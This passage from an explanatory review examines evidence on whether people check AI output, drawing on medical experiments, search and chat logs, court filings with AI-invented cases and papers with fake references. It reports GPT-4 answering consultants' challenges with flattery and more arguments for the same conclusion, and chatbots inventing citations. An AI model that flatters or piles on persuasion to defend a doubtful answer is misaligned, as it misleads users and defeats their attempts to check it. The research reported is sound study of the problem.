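The experiment measured whether participants caught errors, but not whether they would have checked the answers. Someone who rated the wrong dose 4 out of 5 might still have phoned a pharmacist before taking it. But the result is worrying for anyone who checks only when an answer looks suspicious, because most of these wrong answers evidently didn't look suspicious to participants. Yet nearly half of the users in Warren and colleagues' earlier survey were at least quite confident that they could judge a chatbot's accuracy.

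Knowledge of the subject should matter a lot in this task. A physics teacher would see the mistake about the block at once, and most people who keep snake plants know not to water them every day. The researchers collected demographic details before the experiment, but their analysis compares only topics, displays, and right and wrong answers. With more than 5,000 participants, they could have made at least a rough comparison of men with women or graduates with non-graduates.

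### Doctors given faulty advice

Before chatbots became common, psychologists and radiologists were already studying whether doctors catch more of an AI's medical errors than the public does, as their training should allow. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Showing them a visual explanation of the advice didn't solve the problem.

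The clearest comparison by experience level comes from a study of mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

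| Experience of radiologist | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to read the mammogram correctly, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, the groups did about equally well. A hospital whose AI is usually right might therefore see little difference between its junior and senior staff until the AI fails.

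A small study with language models shows the first half of this pattern. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, worked on five cases of rare blood diseases. At first, the specialists scored higher than the others. After everyone saw the model's suggested diagnoses, the differences between levels were no longer statistically significant. With such small groups, sizeable differences could have gone undetected, but the suggestions clearly helped.

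#### Doctors with AI training

The main randomised trial of faulty chatbot advice is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's advice and ordinary medical resources. Half of the doctors received sound advice on all six patients. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the patients.

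The doctors did not have to use the advice. About 70% of them in both groups used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, which summarizes the trial for doctors.

The doctors who received sound advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected doctors' scores only on the three patients they concerned, the gap for those patients would be about 28 points.

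The 14-point difference is relative to doctors who had correct advice for every patient, not to doctors working alone. A doctor who recognized and ignored all three errors would still have had less help than the comparison group, and might have scored lower for that reason. The difference therefore combines the effect of being misled with the effect of missing out on good advice. A third group with no AI would have separated them.

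The trial shows that doctors could still be misled by bad advice after 20 hours of AI training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in the trial had taken the course.

#### When doctors read the sources

Doctors might catch more of an AI's errors if they had to look at the evidence behind its advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that answers questions about skin diseases and shows the guideline and textbook passages it relied on. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries took part. For each of 16 questions, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

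The procedure made every doctor do a check on every question. The system raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI was wrong on roughly one question in eight, which is closer to ordinary use than the experiments in which half the answers were wrong.

In 48 cases, the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their correct answer in 31 of these cases (65%), but this depended heavily on what they made of the sources:

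- When they judged that none of the sources supported the AI, they kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases.
- When they judged that at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

Reading a source may therefore make a doctor more convinced of a wrong answer, because a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the AI's answer is correct. But there were only 48 cases, and the researchers didn't decide at random which wrong answers would come with convincing sources, so the questions where the wrong answer looked well supported may just have been harder. The possibility still matters well beyond dermatology, because reading a source is one of the most common ways people say they check AI.

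Twenty of the doctors had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training, and three were still in training. The 48 cases average about one per doctor, too few to tell whether the experienced doctors were harder to mislead.

#### A more encouraging result

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists assessed patients with the help of a language model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of AMIE's responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with the model than without it.

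Several factors may explain the difference. The cardiologists were working in their own specialty, and nobody had planted errors to mislead them. They often described the errors they found as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. They could also question the model about a doubtful statement, and it would then correct itself. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they overlooked.

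These studies suggest that expertise in a subject helps people catch errors, but that experts still miss many. The best evidence for this comes from radiologists using a simulated system, since no trial with a language model has compared enough junior and senior doctors on faulty advice. None of the studies compares doctors with nurses, lawyers or programmers, so they can't show which occupation catches the most errors.

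### Knowing about AI

In the Melbourne study, employees who rated their own AI literacy highly also said they engaged more critically with AI output. The experiments, which recorded what people did, provide less support for this link.

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, chatbot literacy had no statistically significant effect on whether people opened other pages. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the odds to a fourfold increase. People with higher literacy did give better answers when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers suggest that literacy affects how well people judge what they find, not whether they look. If so, a survey that measures only checking would miss literacy's main benefit, which is catching errors.

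That explanation is plausible but uncertain. The literacy scale asked people how familiar they were with terms such as "transformer" and "retrieval-augmented generation", and people who know such terms may also be better educated or better at quizzes. The researchers couldn't rule this out because their statistical models didn't include education.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), a study of school science, found that students' ratings of their own knowledge of generative AI didn't predict how they managed their use of a language model during a task, or how well they did in the end. This fits Verí's finding that self-rated and tested AI literacy are almost unrelated.

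People also find it hard to judge how much AI has helped them. The paper *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser", as evidence of a disconnect between people's performance and their metacognition (their ability to monitor their own thinking). Someone who gets more answers right with a chatbot may be no better at knowing which ones are right.

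In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students who had not yet started their clinical placements worked on a diagnosis before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students, most of all for those who had done badly at first, and got worse for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by AI more than students whose accuracy stayed the same. So the students could tell that AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. A student who can't tell that they have switched from a right diagnosis to a wrong one has no particular reason to check the new diagnosis.

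### Gender

Only one of these experiments compares women with men. In *Gender Differences in the Use of ChatGPT as Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Mashburn, Weuthen and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 27 people in Germany, 17 women and 10 men, who used ChatGPT to research three cases in occupational medicine (the treatment and prevention of diseases caused by work). Twenty-one were medical students and six were doctors. The researchers counted the errors ChatGPT made on its own and didn't plant any.

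Women and men didn't differ significantly in diagnostic accuracy. ChatGPT tended to hallucinate more in its replies to women, but the women didn't make more mistakes as a result. Mashburn and colleagues think the women may have reviewed the output more thoroughly. On multiple-choice questions, women more often asked ChatGPT for all the possible answers and then chose for themselves, while men more often gave it the five options and relied on its choice.

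This difference would be interesting if it held up in a larger study, but the researchers inferred it from the chat records and didn't measure whether anyone looked up an answer elsewhere. The women also seem to have known more about the subject. Before using ChatGPT, 9 of 14 women but only 1 of 8 men knew that Germany doesn't recognise a certain bile duct cancer as an occupational disease. People who already know the subject are more likely to notice a hallucination, whatever their gender.

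We can learn even less from the finding of no significant difference in accuracy, because the sample is so small. In the first case, for example, participants had to choose the official code for a disease caused by asbestos. Five of the 14 women (36%) and two of the eight men (25%) got it right. The 95% confidence interval for that 11-point gap, calculated from these numbers, runs from about 28 points in the men's favour to 50 points in the women's. The result is compatible with women being much better at this, men being much better, or no difference. The sample was even smaller by the third case, when only 15 people were left.

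Researchers would need nearly 300 women and 300 men to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of 11 points on a question like this. Yazan and colleagues had 104 women in their experiment, enough to detect only a larger gap. Warren and colleagues had several thousand participants of both sexes, and could answer the question for at least one kind of error by reanalysing their data.

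## What usage logs and records of failure show

Browsing records and chat logs show what people do with AI on an ordinary day, whereas people in an experiment know they are being watched. Court decisions and withdrawn reports show some of the AI errors that users let through. Few of these records include the user's age or gender, though court records distinguish lawyers from people who represent themselves.

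### Clicks on the sources of AI summaries

The AI summaries that Google shows above some search results usually link to their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults who had installed a tracking app. In March 2025, 12,593 of their searches produced an AI summary. The participants clicked on a source in the summary in 1% of their visits to those pages.

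About 522 of the 900 saw at least one summary that month. If each search was one visit, they clicked on cited sources about 126 times in total. Even if every click came from a different person, at most about a quarter of them opened a source. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be a little over a third. In Warren and colleagues' survey, reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common ways people said they checked chatbot answers. The gap is striking, though people may treat chatbots and search summaries differently.

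The researchers counted a click if the next page a person visited was one of the first three sources in the summary. They had to rerun the searches in April to see the summaries, and some had probably changed by then, so they may have missed a few clicks. They also couldn't tell whether people clicked to check the summary or just to read more.

People can also check a summary in ways that a count of clicks on its sources misses. They might open an ordinary search result, as people did in 8% of visits to pages with a summary. That can be a better check than opening the summary's own source, since it may give an independent answer. They might also go straight to a website they trust, use a device without the tracking app, or ask a friend.

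People ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not have caused this difference, because Google shows them more often for searches phrased as questions, and many questions need only a short answer. Someone who wants to know how many ounces are in a pound has little reason to open a second page, with or without a summary.

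Pew didn't publish the clicks by age, gender or occupation, and with only about 126 clicks, a breakdown would have been imprecise. For example, a split of 55 by men and 71 by women could easily arise by chance even if both were equally likely to click. The records are from early 2025, and the summaries and people's habits may have changed since.

### Questions typed to a chatbot

Chat logs show whether people challenge an answer in the conversation itself. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. A Claude model read each conversation and marked which of 11 things the user had done. Three of these concern the quality of the answers: checking facts, questioning Claude's reasoning and pointing out missing context.

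Most of the published results compare kinds of conversation, but they can be used to estimate how common some of these behaviours are. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined the work over several messages as in other conversations. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* puts the difference at 14.7 percentage points. These figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in about 18% of conversations with refinement and 3% of the others, or about 16% overall. A similar calculation gives about 20% for pointing out missing context.

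Anthropic recommends refining answers over several messages, partly because refining is linked to questioning answers. However, questioning an answer is itself a kind of follow-up, so the two would be correlated even if refining did not make people more critical.

Users were less critical when Claude produced a finished product, such as a document, app or piece of code. They were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points (about a fifth) less likely to question the reasoning. Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking, that facts may matter less in such tasks, or that users may test the product elsewhere. The last explanation is likely for code, since programmers mostly check code by running it.

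The index mainly captures weak checks, such as asking Claude to explain its reasoning, and misses stronger ones, such as looking up the answer in a textbook.

In September 2026, Anthropic published interviews with 129 people who had signed up for its AI courses. Of these, 51% described checking Claude's work against something external, such as a source document, a test, a colleague or another AI. These are self-reports from keen users, most of whom use AI daily, so the figure is weak evidence about the public. But it suggests that much of the checking does not appear in the chat.

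Anthropic compared the 11 behaviours across days of the week and six languages, but not by age, gender or occupation. The rates of most behaviours differed by 3 percentage points or less between languages. EY's survey found much larger gaps between countries in how many people say they review AI output. Countries may therefore differ less in what people do than in what they report doing, though language is only a rough guide to country.

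### Consultants who challenged the model

A study of Boston Consulting Group consultants suggests that checking an answer inside the chat can backfire. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes how Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a company's clothing brands deserved investment. The company was fictitious, so the study was closer to an experiment than to ordinary client work.

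Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation or pointed out inconsistencies. It typically replied with more statistics supporting the same recommendation. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept its conclusion. When questioned further, it offered a wider mix of arguments and reassurance. So a consultant who began with doubts could end up with a longer and more convincing case for a wrong answer.

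Downes, who writes about education technology, reasonably objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have a correct answer. Newer models may respond differently to a challenge, and there is nothing wrong with defending a good recommendation. The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how often consultants accepted something false.

The number of consultants is also unclear. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives it as 244, and neither account explains how that number relates to the 72. If the 72 were the ones out of 244 who tried to validate the answers, about 30% did so in the chat. All the consultants worked for one firm, so the study can't show whether consultants check more than people in other jobs.

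The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, but one in five people in F-Secure's poll check an answer by asking the same chatbot again.

### Court filings with invented cases

Logs seldom show whether an answer was wrong, but court decisions do, because a judge or an opponent looked for the cited case and couldn't find it. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, along with some in which a party alleged AI use but the court didn't confirm it.

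Charlotin's database of hallucinations in legal filings had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 2,334 by late November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). But Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

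The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the number could fall even if people don't check AI output more than before.

Some of the fall may also disappear as he finds more decisions. The database held 2,184 cases on October 10 and grew by 150 over roughly the next six weeks. That is more than the total listed for the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

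A fall in invented cases also doesn't mean that AI makes subtler legal errors less often. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points their client didn't need to give up.

#### Lawyers and people representing themselves

Most of the people in the database represented themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded it in October 2026 and counted 885 American entries for self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, June 2026) and *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, October 2025) reported similar splits. Lawyers made up a smaller share of a separate British collection, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

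| Count | Entries | Representing themselves | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfefferkorn, US, October 2025 | 274 | 58% | 42% |
| UNC Law Library, US, June 2026 | 1,058 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Vaquill, US, October 2026 | 1,492 | 59% | 39% |
| Lee, UK, October 2026 | 100 | 64% | 18% |

The three American counts all use Charlotin's database, so their agreement shows only that the split stayed stable as the database grew. In Lee's collection, the remaining 18% involve several roles or an unclear one. The collection also includes suspected and disputed errors, and Lee warns that the percentages are not comparative error rates.

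The split in the table depends on how many filings each group makes, how often it uses AI, and how closely courts and opponents read what it files, as well as on how much it checks. Lawyers have the training and usually the legal databases to check more, but the table alone doesn't show that they do.

By Vaquill's count, the American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October 12. The first famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was in June 2023, so the profession had plenty of warning before the increase. But lawyers' use of AI also grew over this period, and judges and opponents learned to look for invented cases.

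#### Firm size

Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases involving lawyers or paralegals, up to early October 2025, and looked up the size of each firm. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 firms in all, counting two government offices.

| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
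| Government | 2 | 2% |

Solo practices and small firms accounted for 90% of the cases. Lawyers who practise alone may check less, but the figure may also reflect how common these firms are, since Pfefferkorn notes that they dominate the American legal profession. If they filed 90% of all AI-assisted documents, they would account for about 90% of the cases even if firm size made no difference.

Large firms may also catch more of their errors before filing, or do more work that never reaches a court, though only the first would be a real advantage. Plaintiffs' lawyers were involved in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. A small firm that sues a large company is likely to face opponents with the time and money to look up every citation, so its errors may be more likely to be found.

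The database does not record a lawyer's age, gender or years in practice. But court records name the lawyers, and Pfefferkorn used those names to find their firms. A researcher could similarly use the names to look up when each lawyer qualified, then compare these lawyers with others who file in the same courts. Such a study should count lawyers as well as cases, because five lawyers appeared in more than one of Pfefferkorn's cases, including one who was called out in four cases within 30 days.

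#### Sanctions

Courts seem to punish lawyers more heavily than people who represent themselves. Among 50 recent decisions in a copy of Charlotin's database from early May 2026, 9 of the 18 involving lawyers list a sum of money, compared with none of the 28 involving people who represented themselves. More than half of those 28 people received a warning, sometimes along with another measure, such as losing the right to file long documents. The decisions cover only about two weeks.

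Vaquill found that 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, in an Oregon case. These amounts include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. In another 2026 case, in Massachusetts, a judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

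Vaquill also counted 116 entries with a professional sanction, about one in five. In one case, a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they tried to correct the filing.

In some cases, lawyers caught the error but didn't properly correct it. A Colorado lawyer found the invented cases before his hearing but didn't tell the judge, and then falsely blamed an intern. In the Oregon case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the legal claims those cases were supposed to support. More than half of the people in Sajjad and colleagues' survey said they would do something similar with a fake reference in a research paper.

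The database can't show whether fines make lawyers check AI output, because a lawyer who reads about a $3,000 fine and then looks up every citation never appears in it.

### The missing denominator

The court database can't be used to calculate a failure rate for lawyers or for people representing themselves, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings each group made.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. (A complaint is the document that starts a lawsuit.) But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as AI-written, depending on its settings.

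That range is wide enough to reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings from lawyers and 1,000 from people representing themselves, and finds invented cases in four of the first group and six of the second, which matches the American split of roughly 40 to 60. The table shows the failure rate among AI-assisted filings under two assumptions about who used AI.

| Assumption | Lawyers | Representing themselves |
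|---|---|---|
| Lawyers used AI for 100 filings, the others for 980 | 4% | 0.6% |
| Lawyers used AI for 980 filings, the others for 100 | 0.4% | 6% |

With the same ten failures, lawyers do more than six times worse in the first row and about 15 times better in the second. Neither assumption is realistic, but they show how little we can learn from the raw counts.

The Stanford team calibrated its detectors with documents from Charlotin's database, because AI had almost certainly helped to write them. The detectors may miss careful users, since someone who rewrites the AI's draft and checks each case will produce a filing that looks less like the ones in the database. If the detectors miss many such filings, the failure rate will look too high.

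Even an accurate failure rate wouldn't measure how often people check AI output, because some people check and miss the error, while others don't check and avoid failure by luck.

Records of AI failure are also unreliable for comparing professions. Lawyers appear in them prominently, but that is poor evidence that lawyers are more careless than other professionals, because few people outside the courts have an opponent looking for their mistakes.

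National Magazine, a Canadian legal publication, reports 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. One careless filing can contain several invented cases, so counting citations rather than decisions would give more weight to people who checked nothing.

### Invented references in research papers

The problem is easier to estimate in research, because anyone can take a random sample of published papers and look up the references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature* and Grounded AI, a company that sells software for checking references. They sampled more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, all from 2025. The software ranked them by risk, and *Nature* staff checked the 100 most suspicious by hand.

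Of those 100, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist, 22 had flagged references that all turned out to be to real works, and 13 were unclear. The 65 make up about 1.6% of the whole sample. If the same share held across the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have an invalid reference. The true figure is probably higher, since the software had flagged a few hundred other publications that nobody checked by hand.

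This figure is a share of all publications, so it avoids one weakness of the court database. But the number of publications whose authors used AI is still unknown. If half did, the failure rate among AI users would be about 3.2%, and if a tenth did, it would be about 16%.

Computer scientists presumably know better than most people that chatbots invent references, but that evidently isn't enough to keep such references out of their papers. Naddaf and Quill cite an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers at three computer-science conferences, in which the share with a potentially invented reference rose from about 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and invented references, also found such references in papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Computer scientists may use AI more than researchers in other fields,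 so these figures don't show that they check its output less.

Authors miss more errors than published papers show, because editors catch some before publication. One political science editor told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 for fake references. Grounded AI says its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. Those submissions came from publishers trying out the software, so they may not be typical. But someone other than the authors probably does a good deal of the checking now.

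One published error got past a team that said it had checked its references. A paper in a dental journal cited a computer scientist's work with the wrong journal name and a broken link. A co-author said that ChatGPT had helped find references and that the team had independently verified them all, but this one had slipped in during drafting. The computer scientist noticed the error because he didn't recognise the paper listed as his, but most readers would have had no reason to suspect it.

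*Nature* found no clear differences between the five publishers. It didn't compare authors by gender, age or career stage, but a later study could try to, since papers name their authors.

### Withdrawn consultancy reports

Consultancy reports aren't peer reviewed and usually have no opponents to challenge them. In late 2025, the Canadian branch of EY, the firm behind the survey on reviewing AI output, published a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty schemes. GPTZero tried to trace every source and reported in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that almost all the web addresses in the source list were broken or fake, and more than half of the titles didn't match a real source.

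Of the 27 references in EY Canada's cybersecurity report, 16 were invented, according to a GPTZero email quoted in Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*. National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* gives a figure of more than 70%, but that includes references that were broken or otherwise wrong. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* reported in May 2026 that EY Canada had removed the report from its website.

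The report credited two partners and a senior manager, but their names don't show who drafted it, who was supposed to check the references, or whether a junior colleague had already missed the same errors. Reports by senior people are also more likely to be published, where outsiders can examine them. The case is therefore weak evidence for the survey finding that executives trust AI over their own judgment more often than other employees do.

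A financial technology blog had cited one of the report's invented sources, a supposed McKinsey study, six months earlier. Someone checking the report in a hurry might have searched for the title, found the blog, and taken it as evidence that the study existed. The link in EY's list led only to McKinsey's homepage.

GPTZero found the errors because it had begun scanning large consulting firms' public reports for invented references, a practice that also advertises the software it sells. It can't scan the reports that consultants send privately to clients.

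## Whether confidence, time pressure and training explain the differences

Men are more confident with chatbots than women, some jobs leave little time for checking, and some employers teach their staff about AI while others don't. Any of these might make one group check more than another. But a factor explains a gap between two groups only if all of the following are true:

- Changing the factor changes how much people check.
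- The two groups differ in it.
- The gap shrinks when researchers compare people who are alike in it.

Suppose women check 60% of AI answers and men check 50%, men are more confident, and confident people check less. If confidence explains the whole gap, women and men who are equally confident will check equally often. If they still differ by ten points, confidence doesn't explain the gap.

Two surveys have adjusted for other factors. Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for how often employees use AI, and young, well-paid and trained employees still reported more complacent use, so heavier use can't fully explain the differences. After Fawzy and colleagues adjusted for programming experience, they could no longer tell whether professionals check more than untrained people.

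The evidence on confidence, time and training doesn't get that far:

| Explanation | Does it change checking? | Do groups differ in it? | Does the gap shrink? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence and trust | Closely linked to checking, but the cause is unclear | Men are slightly more confident than women | Untested |
| Time pressure | Some people say so, but the one experiment is inconclusive | Probably between jobs, little sign of it between men and women | Untested |
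| Training | It makes people warier, but its effect on checking is unclear | Yes between countries, and perhaps between men and women | Untested |

No large study has shown that men and women check AI output at different rates, so there may be no gender gap for confidence, time pressure or training to explain.

### Confidence in the AI and confidence in oneself

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work at least once a week. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools. Each participant described up to three real tasks they had used AI for, and participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the 936 tasks.

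In this study, critical thinking included checking as well as tasks such as rewriting a prompt or changing the tone of an email. Checking was a large part of it. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing the output with outside sources or their own knowledge, and 23 described looking at the sources the AI cited.

For each task, participants also rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The table shows how the odds of reporting critical thinking change when a rating is one point higher and the others stay the same. (The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so −0.69 means multiplying the odds by e to the power of −0.69, or about 0.5.)

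| Kind of confidence | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| That the AI can do the task | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| That I can do the task without AI | +0.26 | 1.30 |
| That I can evaluate the AI's output | +0.31 | 1.36 |

If someone has a 59% chance of thinking critically about a task, one more point of confidence in the AI is associated with a lower chance, about 42%. More confidence in oneself is associated with a higher chance.

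These effects nearly cancel out in a person who is more confident on all three scales. The coefficients add up to −0.12, so one more point on each scale would lower a 59% chance only to about 56%. Pew's finding that more men than women are highly confident in using chatbots is therefore weak evidence about checking, since men may have more faith in the AI, in themselves or in both.

The results don't show that confidence changes how people think. Participants rated their confidence after the task, so noticing an AI mistake could have led someone to report both critical thinking and low confidence in the AI. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation. Yazan and colleagues' finding on trust and checking has a similar weakness.

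General trust in AI was not linked to critical thinking after controlling for people's confidence in the AI on the particular task. A person may trust a chatbot with grammar but not with tax law. If so, asking whether women or older people trust AI in general misses much of what affects their behaviour.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on a general habit of reflecting on their work had about 1.7 times the odds of reporting critical thinking.

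#### Gender, age and occupation in the same survey

Women's odds of reporting critical thinking were about 1.4 times men's, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The differences between age groups, and between occupations at high and low risk of automation, weren't significant either.

The analysis by Lee and colleagues can't show whether confidence explains the demographic gaps, because their only model of critical thinking already included the confidence ratings. Anyone with the data could quickly test whether confidence accounts for a gender gap by refitting the model without those ratings and checking whether the gap is larger.

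The age comparison is weaker still. About 72% of the participants were under 35 and only seven were 55 or older.

### How much more confident men are

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence gap more directly in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. Their main analysis covers 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning about facts. For each answer, they gave the probability that it was right. They could then revise both, some after seeing an AI's answer, some after seeing its answer and its stated confidence, and the rest without help. The AI answers came from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1, all now well out of date.

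| Help | Confidence at the start (women, men) | Accuracy at the start (women, men) | Rise in accuracy, in points (women, men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0%, 68.9% | 65.4%, 64.4% | 0.4, 0.2 |
| AI's answer | 64.2%, 68.8% | 63.5%, 62.5% | 5.8, 6.0 |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 66.9%, 70.0% | 60.6%, 64.1% | 9.1, 6.0 |

Men were more confident at the start in every group, but more accurate in only one. On average, the gap was about 3 points in confidence and about half a point in accuracy. The confidence gap is real but small. If we picked one man's answer and one woman's at random, the man would be more confident about 54% of the time, according to a rough calculation from the published figures.

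Women's accuracy rose more than men's when they saw how confident the AI was, and the researchers suggest that this kind of help might reduce gender differences in performance. I would be cautious about relying on that result.

Women gained more than men in only one of the two groups that saw AI answers, and a difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time even if men and women benefited equally. Women in that group had also started out less accurate, so they had more wrong answers to correct.

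Seeing the AI's answer affected confidence far more than gender did. When the AI also stated its confidence, both women and men became about 16 points more confident, but accuracy rose by only 9 points for women and 6 for men. This fits the gap that Fernandes, Villa and colleagues described between how well people perform and how well they think they perform.

When people were already fairly sure of an answer, the AI's answer made little difference. Self-confidence may therefore protect people from an AI's mistakes but also reduce how much it helps them. But Sun and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, not whether anyone checked the AI's output.

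### Whether doubt leads to checking or to using AI less

Women seem to doubt AI slightly more than men. Lean In surveyed 1,015 American adults in March 2026, and 22% of women and 17% of men questioned whether AI is accurate. Lean In describes women as 29% more likely to question it, which makes a five-point gap sound large. If about half the respondents were women, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0 to 10 points.

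A five-point gap between women and men in doubting AI can't explain a large difference in checking. Even if everyone who doubted AI checked its answers and nobody else did, women would be only five percentage points more likely than men to check. If 80% of doubters and 50% of everyone else checked, the difference would be 1.5 points.

Doubt could also lead people to use AI less, and so to let fewer errors through unchecked. An experiment by Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, suggests that it does both. They gave people seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. (In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, not 10.) Some participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and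 the obvious wrong answer to others.

People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles, and when it gave a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny.

Participants who trusted AI one standard deviation more had 1.6 times the odds of opening the chat and, once they had opened it, 3.5 times the odds of following wrong advice. The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, but participants in this experiment didn't find out which answers were right, so the AI's mistakes were less likely to lower their trust.

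Outside the laboratory, doubt doesn't seem to stop many women from using AI altogether. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) found that the share of American women who use chatbots rose from 28% in 2024 to 47% in 2026, although women were still more pessimistic about AI than men. Women use chatbots less often than men, but doubts about accuracy may not be the reason. In a February poll by SurveyMonkey (2026), 41% of women and 34% of men felt that using AI at work is cheating. Lean In's *The AI gender gap* suggests lack of recognition as another reason, since men were more likely to be praised for using AI at work.

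A survey could examine how doubts about AI's accuracy affect what people do by asking those who have such doubts what they did the last time they needed an answer. They might have asked a chatbot and checked its answer, asked one without checking, or looked elsewhere from the start.

### The cost of a check

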